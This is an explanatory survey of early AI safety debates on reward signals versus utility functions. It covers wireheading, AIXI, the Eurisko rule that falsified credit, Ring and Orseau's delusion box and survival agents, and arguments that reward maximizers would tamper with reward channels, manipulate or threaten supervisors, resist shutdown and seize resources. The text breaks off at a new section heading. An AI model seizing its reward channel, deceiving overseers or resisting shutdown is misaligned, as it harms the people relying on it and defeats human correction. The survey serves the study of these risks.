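# Explicit utility functions versus reward signals in early debates on giving AI its values, 2008 to 2014

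## What are a reward signal and a utility function?

Between 2008 and 2014 a small group of computer scientists and philosophers argued over how to give a highly capable artificial intelligence its goals. One method is to send the machine a number, the reward signal, when it does well, and to build it so that it acts to make those numbers large. Another is to store inside the machine a rule, the utility function, that assigns a value to each possible outcome. Most of the group thought the first method was dangerous because a sufficiently capable machine might take control of whatever delivers the number. They disagreed about how far the second method avoids that danger.

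In this literature, an agent is any system that repeatedly acts on an environment and receives input from it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, divides this exchange into numbered cycles. In cycle *k* the agent outputs an action, the environment responds with a perception, and cycle *k* + 1 begins. The full record of actions and perceptions so far is the interaction history, which is the only information the agent has when it picks its next action. For a reinforcement learner, Hutter splits each perception into an ordinary observation, such as a camera image or a board position, and a number, the reward. The reward channel is the physical route by which that number reaches the agent, such as a wire, a memory cell or a person pressing a button.

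Hutter let the reward come from outside the agent because, he wrote, humans will eventually be the agent's environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

Utility functions come from economics. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the plan makes each outcome. A plan with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 2 has an expected utility of 6. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximizing expected utility. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) illustrates what can go wrong when preferences are inconsistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending time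 and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. The theorem describes only behaviour, so the agent need not contain a utility function. Writers in this debate usually meant something stronger, a function that the machine holds and uses to rank its plans.

### Two decision rules

Write *h* for the history so far, *a* for an action the agent could take now, and *m* for the last cycle of its life. A reinforcement learner chooses the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards:

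$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m \mid h, a \,\right]$$

An agent with a utility function over histories chooses the action with the highest expected utility of the whole history:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, U(h_{1:m}) \mid h, a \,\right]$$

Here "arg max" is the action that makes the rest of the expression largest, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen next, weighted by the agent's own probabilities and assuming the agent keeps choosing by the same rule. The complete history at the end of the agent's life is $h_{1:m}$. Both agents predict and plan in the same way, and their rules differ only in the quantity inside the brackets.

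Omohundro argued for goals about the world using the example of a chess machine with an internal counter labelled "games won". Suppose there are two such machines. In each cycle, machine A receives a reward equal to the counter's latest increase, so its total reward is the counter's total increase. Machine B has a utility function that counts the games it actually wins. As long as only an accurate scoring program can change the counter, the two machines play identical chess, so an observer could not tell them apart.

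Suppose each machine has time for ten games, wins six in ten on average, and could instead spend that time trying to overwrite the counter with its maximum of 999. Playing has an expected value of 6 for both machines. For machine A, an attempt to overwrite the counter that succeeds with probability *p* is worth 999*p*, which is more than playing if *p* is above about 0.6 per cent. For machine B, the attempt is worth nothing because it wins no games. These figures are illustrative, but the attempt's value to the two machines would differ widely for almost any counter that can hold numbers much larger than a score earned by playing.

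Machine B is harder to specify than it looks because its function *U* takes a history as input, and a history contains only the agent's actions and sensor inputs. It doesn't record which games the machine actually won. The machine has to infer that from the positions it sees, and false sensor readings could corrupt the inference.

The two rules are also not sharply distinct. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) defines a utility function as any rule that gives each history a value between 0 and 1. He treats the reinforcement learner as a special case in which the value of a history equals its latest reward. Machine A is therefore a utility maximizer too, though an unusual one. Hutter calls the sum of future rewards the agent's "utility", and Yampolskiy (2013), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, uses "reward function" and "utility function" as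 synonyms. Readers of these papers have to check each time what the function takes as its input.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, started instead from reward. His reward hypothesis of 2004, quoted in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. That number has to reach the agent from outside by some route, and the dispute was about what an agent might do to that route.

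### AIXI

Most of the formal papers used AIXI as their model agent. AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that could be producing its perceptions. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so shorter programs start with more weight. This preference comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. As AIXI perceives more, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted its perceptions well, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the programs by weight. No computer can carry out this calculation. Even Hutter's simplified version, which considers only programs up to length *l* that run within time *t*, needs computing time of the order of *t*·2<sup>*l*</sup>.

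Nobody can build AIXI, but it is still useful to theorists because its faults are hard to blame on a shortage of computing power. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI as defined covers only agents that maximize an external reward, and they had to extend the mathematics to allow other utility functions. Genewein and colleagues also explain that none of AIXI's hypotheses about the world can include AIXI itself, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable.

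A real robot, by contrast, is in the same physical environment as the wire that carries its reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) based their agents closely on AIXI but let them alter their own inputs. In a second stage, they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code.

### Wireheading, in rats and in Eurisko

What machine A does to its counter is called wireheading, a term that comes from neuroscience. Yampolskiy defines it as triggering the reward system directly instead of doing the things that normally earn the reward. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported experiments in which they implanted a wire electrode in a part of a rat's brain that is active in reward, and let the rat press a lever to give itself a small pulse of current. As Yampolskiy recounts this line of research, rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified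 grid to reach it, and lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, until they died early. He finds wireheading, loosely defined, throughout human life. For example, counterfeiters print money without producing any of the goods whose value it should measure, and some students break into the school's computer to change their grades.

The rat is an imperfect model for the worry about machines, because Olds and Milner implanted the electrode and the rat only had to find the lever. The argument about AI concerns a system that works out how to trigger its own reward without help.

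In current usage, reward hacking means that a system scores well on a flawed measure of a task without doing the task as intended. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes wireheading as the special case in which the system interferes with the measurement itself, which other researchers call reward tampering. A better measure fixes ordinary reward hacking, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

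In 2013 Yampolskiy could offer only two historical examples of wireheading by a machine, both from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford. Eurisko searched for useful concepts and rules of thumb by modifying and recombining the ones it already had. Each had a "worth" of up to 1,000, which the program adjusted based on results. Lenat stored the rules in the same form as everything else, so rules could operate on other rules. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that after some 10,000 simulated battles the program arrived at the fleet that won the 1981 national championship of a war game called Traveller, and that it won again in 1982 after the organizers had changed the rules.

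Some of that success came from loopholes. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, gives the example of crew losses. Under the rules of Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100 or from 82 to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left enough crew to run the ship. This would be reward hacking if the goal were naval design, but Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so it was good play. In either case, Eurisko had not interfered with the scoring.

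A rule called H59 did interfere with it. It was one of the first rules Eurisko produced, and it soon reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat could not at first see what made it so valuable. After monitoring it, he found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code and so to any safeguard he might write. He settled on a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

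Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's description of the second failure. Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its own rules of judgment so that making no errors at all counted as much as making productive discoveries. It could avoid errors by doing nothing, so it did nothing for the rest of the night.

These faults are different, though both are called wireheading. H59 falsified the record without changing the standard of success applied to it, much as machine A would by tampering with its counter. On the "no errors" nights, the standard itself changed, as if machine B had rewritten its utility function to value something easier than chess. Omohundro later argued that a rational agent has strong reason not to make such a change.

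Yampolskiy presents the two cases mostly as proofs of concept, and that seems right. Eurisko generated variations on its rules and favoured those with high ratings, which led it to a rule that did nothing except get a high rating. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it weighed honest work against a faked score and chose the fake. Writers between 2008 and 2014 had in mind an agent that would foresee the same opportunity and plan for it.

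### The value-loading problem

Machine B's goal in chess is easy to state because the rules define a win. Nobody has a comparable definition of what people want from a machine with wide powers. Hutter acknowledged in 2003 that an AI system should be useful to humans, but that outside special cases its designers do not know the utility function in advance. Reward is attractive because a person who cannot define a good result may still recognize one and press the button.

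The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "value-loading problem" for the general difficulty of giving a machine the final goals its makers intend. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) treats "value loading", "value learning" and "value selection" as names for the same thing. Designers seemed to face a choice between a reward signal and a utility function. They could supply the signal, but the machine might take control of it. The machine might leave a utility function alone, but designers could not write down the one they wanted. Much of the work listed below is an attempt to avoid this choice.

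- March 2008: Omohundro presents "The Basic AI Drives" at a workshop in Memphis and argues that capable systems will protect their utility functions.
- August 2011: the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence in Mountain View, California, include two papers on the problem. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, rejects reinforcement learning because maximizing expected reward is not a human goal, and proposes agents that learn an initially unknown utility function from evidence. Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" with which an agent can rewrite its own observations, and conclude that it undermines three of the four kinds of agent they compare.
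- 2012: Hibbard publishes his reply to both papers, which he had submitted in September 2011. He defines utility on the agent's learned model of the world.
- April 2013: Yampolskiy submits his survey of wireheading and its proposed remedies, which appears in 2014. He judges the problem unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the known methods of value loading.
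- November 2014: Hibbard (2014) releases a book-length treatment of the ethics of future AI, free online.

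## Why would a reinforcement learner take over its reward channel?

In January 2005 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, posted an objection to AIXI on the SL4 mailing list. According to a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong (2013), he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

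The programmer Wei Dai had raised a similar worry with Hutter almost three years earlier. AIXI's rewards come from the environment, so some part of the environment has to judge how well the agent is doing. Dai (2002) argued in *Re: decision theory papers* that unless this judge is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit the judge's weaknesses and collect rewards without accomplishing anything, much as drug abusers do. Assuming a clever enough judge only moves the problem elsewhere. Dai suggested putting the evaluation inside the agent and giving it objectives about the hidden state of the world. He wrote that people must have such objectives, since they care about things that will happen after they die. He expected the mathematics to be very difficult.

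In his 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. If there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly. He thought it would probably resist, as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival. That argument works only if tampering is dangerous for the agent. AIXI adds up rewards over its whole life, so it would refuse a hack that got it switched off a week later, but its rule gives it no reason to refuse one that leaves it running.

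### The smiley-face dispute

In June 2006 Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued by email about a related problem. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that engineers train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy. Yudkowsky, in a draft book chapter, asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

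Hibbard (2006) argued in *Reply to AIRisk* that the scenario contradicts itself, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that such a machine looks stupid only to someone who measures stupidity by distance from what the programmers wanted. In a second email with the same title, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as the designers would. In his example, a machine is trained on three human smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". It later meets eighteen new items, including two human smiles and three molecular smileys. The rules "human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen training labels, but they classify the smileys differently.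 A very intelligent machine can easily tell a smiley from a face, but nothing in the new pictures indicates whether the designers wanted the smileys labelled "plus" or "minus".

Yudkowsky thinks timing makes this worse. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody can correct it for making them. Once it can, it would make so many that people's frowns would count for little.

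Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, not a particular algorithm, so the failures of some neural network do not count against it. He also argued that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if it were reinforced for doing so. He had already moved to a design of this kind in 2004. One set of learning processes would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement, and another would learn how to behave, reinforced by the happiness the first set recognized. He disowned the hard-wiring he had proposed in 2001 and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence on it. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the designs, because he thought the new one would lead to tiny speakers chirping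 "Yes! Good job!" instead of smileys.

Hibbard was right that a capable machine could learn what people mean by "human" and "happy", but it would not necessarily act on that meaning. A machine that seeks signs of agreement can use its knowledge of people to predict what will produce those signs. It could know that a loudspeaker is not a person and still build loudspeakers if its reward circuit counted them.

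Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard was mostly about reward hacking, where the criterion for reward is flawed, rather than wireheading. But even if a judge rewarded only real human happiness, the reward would have to reach the machine through some channel, and the machine might take over that channel. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he would have liked to use AIXI as a "mathematically clear example" of a similar failure, but introducing it would have taken far too much space. Five years later, Dewey published an argument built on AIXI's mathematics.

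### Dewey's AI-RL

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* starts from the statistician I. J. Good's prediction that ultraintelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves. If they did, how well human values fared would depend on the machines' goals, so Dewey examined what goals reinforcement learning could give them.

His test case is AI-RL, a simplified AIXI that he treats as a physical machine in the real world. It chooses by the ordinary rule of a reinforcement learner, with the average written out:

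$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h_{1:m}} \left(r_k + \dots + r_m\right) P(h_{1:m} \mid h, a)$$

The sum runs over every complete history that could follow an action, and *P* is the probability the machine gives to that history.

Suppose a supervisor wants AI-RL to grow tomatoes and presses a reward button for every ripe crop. If two histories have identical rewards, the sum of rewards is the same even if the greenhouse is full of tomatoes in one and, in the other, the machine has taped the button down and left the beds empty. Tomatoes can affect the choice only through *P*, by making some rewards more likely than others, so AI-RL grows them only as long as that is the most promising way to get the button pressed. The human goal is instrumental for AI-RL, a means to getting rewards. Dewey therefore expects real-world reinforcement learners to often work at cross-purposes to people.

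If a machine can only open vents and water plants, a designer can arrange the greenhouse so that growing tomatoes is its best way to get reward, even though it doesn't care about tomatoes. A more capable machine could also mislead the supervisor about the crop, pressure him into pressing the button, or run a wire past the button. The designer has to make honest work more rewarding than every such method, including those nobody has thought of, because a single more rewarding method is enough to draw the machine away from the tomatoes. So AI-RL becomes harder to use as it becomes more intelligent. A draft of Dewey's paper that Tyler (2011) shared with an online discussion group had an appendix called "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly".

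Punishment can deter a machine from tampering with its reward channel only if the supervisor would notice the attempt in time. A punishment is a low reward sent through that same channel, so it no longer arrives once the machine controls the channel.

During training, ripe crops and button presses always occur together, so "crops bring reward" and "button presses bring reward" fit AI-RL's record equally well, just as Yudkowsky's two rules fit the same fifteen labels in the smiley example. But the reward really comes from the button, and a better learner is more likely to work this out. A reward maximizer also has a motive to run the experiment that would settle the question. The machine in the smiley example, by contrast, could not work out through intelligence alone how its designers wanted it to classify smileys.

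### The delusion box

Dewey's argument leaves open how sure an agent must be that it can control its reward before it stops trying to earn it. Ring and Orseau answered this using the delusion box, a stand-in for any mechanism that lets an agent modify its own inputs.

The delusion box model divides the environment into two parts, an inner environment and the delusion box. The inner environment contains the task and produces an observation, $o^e_t$, in each cycle *t*. The box applies a function *d* to this observation, and the agent receives the result, $o_t = d(o^e_t)$. Each of the agent's actions also has two parts, an ordinary action on the inner environment and a program that the box runs as *d*. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. The agent has to learn from experience that its actions have two parts.

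Each observation a reinforcement learner receives includes a reward between 0 and 1. The agent can program the box to replace that reward with 1 in every cycle and leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it can still observe the world while using the box.

In Statement 1 of their paper, Ring and Orseau claim that the reinforcement learner will use the box. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it expects per cycle if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. They compare two plans by their average reward.

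If the agent programs the box, it gets 1 in every cycle if the box exists, and at worst 0 if it does not:

$$v_{\text{yes}} \ge P \cdot 1 + (1-P) \cdot 0 = P$$

If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets *r* if the box exists, and at best 1 if it does not:

$$v_{\text{no}} \le P \cdot r + (1-P) \cdot 1 = 1 - P(1-r)$$

Programming the box is certain to be the better plan once *P* is greater than 1 − *P*(1 − *r*). Collecting the terms in *P* gives *P*(2 − *r*) > 1, and so

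$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.6 from honest work will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.71. If it expects 0.9, *P* must exceed 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

These are upper limits, and the agent may well switch sooner. The calculation assumes the worst case for trying the box, in which a world without a box gives nothing for the attempt and a perfect score for honest work. Suppose honest work earns *r* in either world and a failed attempt earns half as much. The agent that expects 0.6 from honest work would then switch at a probability of about 0.43, and the agent that expects 0.9 at about 0.82.

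A designer might hope to prevent the switch by rewarding the agent generously, but this would probably only delay it. With *r* at 0.99, the threshold is only about 0.99, and an agent that had tried the box and seen its reward jump to 1 could easily be more confident than that. An agent has nothing to gain from switching only if it already expects the maximum reward in every cycle.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. The algebra behind Statement 1 is simple and sound, but it doesn't show how the agent discovers the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for *P* to be as high as the argument requires. The result describes what a reward maximizer does once it is convinced that such a device exists. It doesn't cover how long the discovery would take or how an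 agent without a ready-made box would build one.

Hibbard (2013) wrote in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that, for reinforcement learners, the delusion box is a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rat.

Requiring the agent to prove that its changes are improvements would not help. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could use the delusion box too. If an agent's utility is its reward, using the box does increase its expected utility.

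### Four assumptions

Dewey's critique and Statement 1 both depend on four assumptions about the agent:

- Its goal is the reward as it arrives at the sensor.
- It plans ahead.
- Its model of the world includes the reward channel.
- It can reach the channel.

An agent that has a motive to tamper with its reward channel but cannot reach it does its task instead. A chess program whose only outputs are legal moves is in this position, provided that no sequence of moves can change how it is scored. Lenat relied on the same kind of protection when he gave Eurisko a layer of code that its rules could not modify. The protection has to cover the whole channel, though, including any person who presses the reward button. A locked cabinet around the wire does not stop the agent from lying to that person or threatening them, the methods Hutter had in mind. A barrier that holds one machine may therefore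 fail against a more capable successor.

If an agent's model of the world leaves out the reward channel, the agent will not plan to interfere with it, though it might do so by accident. Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* reports an argument by Yudkowsky and others that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because it cannot conceive of an outside event changing its own computation. AIXI could still learn to reroute its reward wire, because it needs only to predict which actions come before high rewards. One of its hypotheses could be a program that outputs a reward of 1 after a certain action, and that program need not describe AIXI at all. But AIXI cannot represent damage to itself, so it could reroute the wire without any idea that the same operation might wreck its processor. This makes Hutter's appeal to long-term survival less reassuring, since an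 agent with this limitation is a poor judge of what would destroy it.

Tampering may take time, so whether an agent does it depends partly on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose tampering takes ten cycles without reward, after which the agent receives 1 per cycle for as long as it likes. Over *n* cycles, the agent would receive *n* − 10 by tampering and 0.6*n* by doing its assigned task at 0.6 per cycle. Tampering yields more reward only if the agent plans more than 25 cycles ahead, or more than 100 if the task yields 0.9 per cycle. An agent with a shorter horizon would keep doing the task even if it knew exactly how to tamper.

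Some learners do not plan and only repeat actions that reward has followed in the past. Such a learner has to tamper with its reward channel by accident before it can learn to do it again. Olds and Milner's rats discovered the lever this way, and Eurisko arrived at H59 in much the same way. Whether a learner without foresight takes over its reward channel depends less on its intelligence than on luck and how many different things it tries.

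The assumption about the goal matters most. An agent that aims at tomatoes could understand the button completely and have every means of pressing it, yet gain nothing by doing so. It might interfere with the channel for another reason, such as to stop the supervisor from training it towards a different goal, but the reward itself would not attract it. The other assumptions tend to become true as machines become more capable, so a designer who counts on one of them failing is mostly counting on the machine staying weak. The assumption about the goal depends on what the machine is trying to achieve, not on how capable it is. Dewey, and Ring and Orseau, wrote reward into their agents' rules as the goal. Whether a real machine trained with rewards would come to have that goal is an empirical question that their mathematics does not settle.

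## Would a machine that controlled its own reward be harmless?

A reward maximizer that took over its reward channel could give itself the maximum reward in every cycle. It would no longer be useful to its owners, but it might not be a danger to them either. Yampolskiy reports the view that such a machine would be inert. On this view, any machine intelligent enough to understand and change itself would counterfeit its reward and stop following its orders, so nobody would have a reason to pay for building one.

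The same survey lists worse possibilities. A machine might react dangerously to an attempt to take away points it had already collected. It might turn all the matter it could reach into memory to store an ever larger total. It might subdue or kill everyone because people could lower its reward. Yampolskiy credits that last idea to Yudkowsky.

The memory scenario works only if reward has no upper limit. Ring and Orseau cap it at 1 per cycle, so a machine that already receives 1 can gain only by receiving it for longer. Whether that machine would be harmless then depends on whether it still has reason to act to keep its reward coming.

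### The comparison with drugs

The inert view likens the machine to an addict in a stupor. Dewey objected to this comparison in a footnote to *Learning What to Value*. He wrote that pleasure brings satiation and reduces activity in people, but that an agent following AI-RL's rule keeps acting to maximize its expected future reward after it has hacked the reward channel. The rule contains nothing like satiation, because rewards already received are the same under every plan and so cannot affect which plan is best.

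Olds and Milner's rats, which pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, did not become sated. Yampolskiy notes that direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres does not build up tolerance as drugs do. But a machine that planned ahead would have avoided the rats' early death, because dying would end its reward. Ring and Orseau write that their reinforcement learner, unlike a human drug user, does not lose its capacity to reason.

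Yampolskiy also considers whether competition would eliminate wireheading machines, which would stagnate while others improved themselves. He expects this to work only up to roughly human-level intelligence, because a superintelligence might have no rivals. The argument also assumes that a wireheading machine would be inert, but a machine that has to outlast its rivals to keep its reward has as much reason to improve itself as they do.

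### Agents that can die

The agents in Ring and Orseau's first model are immortal, so they risk nothing by using the delusion box. In the second model, the agent's code is part of the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer runs whatever code is stored there. In each cycle, the agent outputs a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action and a new version of its own code, but the environment determines which code runs next.

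Ring and Orseau define a survival agent whose utility is 1 in each cycle when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise, so its only aim is to preserve that code. In Statement 6, they claim that, under certain conditions, the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like this survival agent.

The argument considers only two programs that could be running, the original agent and a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same ordinary action, always sets the output of the delusion box to 0, and always chooses to remain a simpleton. As long as the original code runs, the agent programs the box to deliver a reward of 1. If the environment swaps in the simpleton, the reward is 0 from then on. Writing $c_0$ for the original code and $c_{t-1}$ for the code that produced the latest action,

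$$r_t = 1 \iff c_{t-1} = c_0$$

The total reward is therefore the number of cycles in which the original code has run, which is what the survival agent maximizes. The two agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

This proof has three special conditions:

- The simpleton is the only possible replacement.
- The agent's observation has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, so the agent can fake its reward and still watch for danger.
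- The agent is the optimal, non-learning version, which already knows how its environment works.

Ring and Orseau think the result has a more general meaning, and that a learning agent should come to behave the same way in the limit. They do not prove either claim.

The condition about the simpleton matters because the reward maximizer protects its code only to keep the reward coming. Suppose the environment could instead install an equally simple program that sets the reward to 1. The reward maximizer would lose nothing in the swap, but the survival agent would lose everything it values. In principle, the reward maximizer's owners could switch it off without resistance by offering it a device that sets the reward to 1 forever, but only if it believed that the device would be at least as safe without its protection.

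Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next input. To cheat, it has to replace its whole input with something predictable, so it can't see threats coming. Whenever it checks for them, it risks prediction errors. The reinforcement learner avoids this dilemma because it needs to fake only its reward and can leave its other observations intact.

An agent that acts to survive is not necessarily aggressive. According to Statement 5, the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. For example, action 1 might be safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one cycle and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this sufficiently likely, it never tries action 0 again, so it will not find out if action 0 later becomes harmless or even the best protection available. A survival agent can therefore be too timid to learn what it needs to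 survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that a different agent, one that seeks a fixed goal, might find a safe place to use the box by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, the last of which would be much more dangerous to people than the other two.

### How much is safety worth?

The value of protection is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a machine pays itself 1 per step for up to *n* steps, and after each step there is a probability *p* that someone shuts it down for good. Its expected total is

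$$V = 1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

| Risk of shutdown per step | Expected reward over 1,000 steps | Expected reward over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 632 | 9.955 |
| 0.01% | 952 | 9.9955 |
| 0.001% | 995 | 9.99955 |

For the machine that plans 1,000 steps ahead, cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% is worth about 320 steps of reward. It would gain overall even if the work took 197 steps, during which it earned nothing and still faced the old risk. Another tenfold cut would add only about 43 steps of reward. A machine that plans ten steps ahead gains about 0.04 steps of reward from the first cut, so it would not give up even one step's reward for it.

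A short horizon or a low remaining risk weakens the agent's motive for defensive work but does not remove it. In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent receives a reward of 1 from the box whatever ordinary action it takes, so it loses no reward by doing defensive work, and even a tiny gain is enough to justify it.

Defence can be risky, however. Suppose a machine could make one move that would end the risk for good if it succeeded but get the machine shut down at once if it failed. With 1,000 steps ahead and a risk of 0.1% per step, the move is worth making if its chance of success is above 63%. At 0.01%, the chance has to be above 95%, so a machine that expects people to leave it alone has much less reason to attack them. But this depends heavily on how far ahead the machine plans. If it plans a million steps ahead at the same 0.01% risk, it expects only about 10,000 steps of reward, so it would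 gamble on a 2% chance of success. These numbers are illustrative, but they are why "it already has what it wants" is weak reassurance about a machine that plans far ahead.

### Bostrom on resources

Bostrom discusses wireheading in a chapter of *Superintelligence* on what he calls malignant failures, which involve human extinction. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to this part of the book, lists wireheading under "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its designers did not foresee. Animals usually have to act in the outside world to reach a desired internal state, but an AI with enough access to its own internals could wirehead by setting that state directly.

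Controlling its own reward would by itself make a machine useless rather than dangerous. The danger comes from another failure Bostrom describes, "infrastructure profusion", in which a machine diverts most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. He argues that even a seemingly limited goal can lead to this. An agent that only wants to make ten paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made ten. Once it seems to have finished, checking again is always worth slightly more to it than doing nothing. A machine that controls its own reward is in a similar position, because it can never be completely certain that the reward will keep coming.

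The guide also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks such scenarios project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that a very intelligent machine need not want to depose anyone. He is right that intelligence does not supply goals, but the calculation above assumes only that the machine prefers more steps of reward to fewer, not that it wishes to dominate.

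One reader of the guide objected that real decision-makers do not maximize. Following the economist Herbert Simon, he argued that people "satisfice", meaning they take an option that is good enough and move on to the next problem. A machine that accepted any plan worth at least 900 would accept one worth 952 and would not need to fortify anything. But it would still fortify if the first acceptable plan it found included doing so.

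### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" in *AI Magazine*. Cohen and Hutter explained the argument for general readers in "The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback", published in *The Conversation*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A reinforcement learner sees the number through a camera and receives it as its reward. They assume the box is always right, which rules out a bad measure of success as the cause of what follows.

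As with the crops and the button in the tomato example, the agent's past rewards fit two explanations. The reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, and from then on the agent tries to maximize the number the camera sees.

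*Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey by researchers on DeepMind's alignment team, lists the paper's assumptions:

- The agent plans over the long term, in an environment it does not already know, to optimize a goal.
- It is at least as good as a human at identifying what its goal might be.
- When uncertain, it seeks knowledge rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers meant (the number on the box) over the physical signal (the number at the camera).
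- Testing the difference costs little whichever of the two is right.
- If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

The paper first defends these assumptions for a fixed source of reward, such as the box, then argues that they could also hold when people provide the reward.

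Most of the assumptions on the list support only the claim that the agent would tamper. The last two also support the claim that tampering would be catastrophic. In Cohen and Hutter's account, the agent never stops trying to raise the probability that the camera will see a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, and the first two would remain threats even if people promised not to interfere. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth. If it could gain that much power and would win that competition, people would have no energy left to live on.

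The DeepMind researchers praise the paper for stating its assumptions clearly and find the magic box useful. But they consider its arguments for expecting catastrophe somewhat brief or weak, and its assumption about long-term planning far from obvious. They also object that the paper gives no justification for assuming the agent will aim at reward, since training might give the agent some other motive.

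The claim that an agent that tampers with its reward would go on to use every joule does need more support. Each extra layer of protection is worth less than the one before, as in the table, and seizing energy creates dangers for the agent as well as removing them. The argument holds if the agent cares about the indefinite future, has no other use for energy, and has become strong enough to take it at little risk. Even if the conclusion is only partly true, it is worrying, because an agent that stopped well short of the last joule could still do great harm.

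Cohen and Hutter propose remedies that target the assumptions. For example, they suggest that governments could ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen also discusses risk-averse agents, agents that imitate people, and "myopic" agents, which in the extreme case choose each action only for the next reward.

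Myopia removes most of the motive to defend a reward channel, but it also removes much of the reason to use reinforcement learning. In the same interview, Cohen describes reinforcement learning as the method for a designer who wants a machine to pursue a long-term goal without merely imitating a human. According to the DeepMind survey's summary of Joseph Carlsmith's report on the risks of power-seeking AI, developers have strong incentives against myopia and do not know how to train for it.

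## Why would an agent with a utility function leave that function alone?

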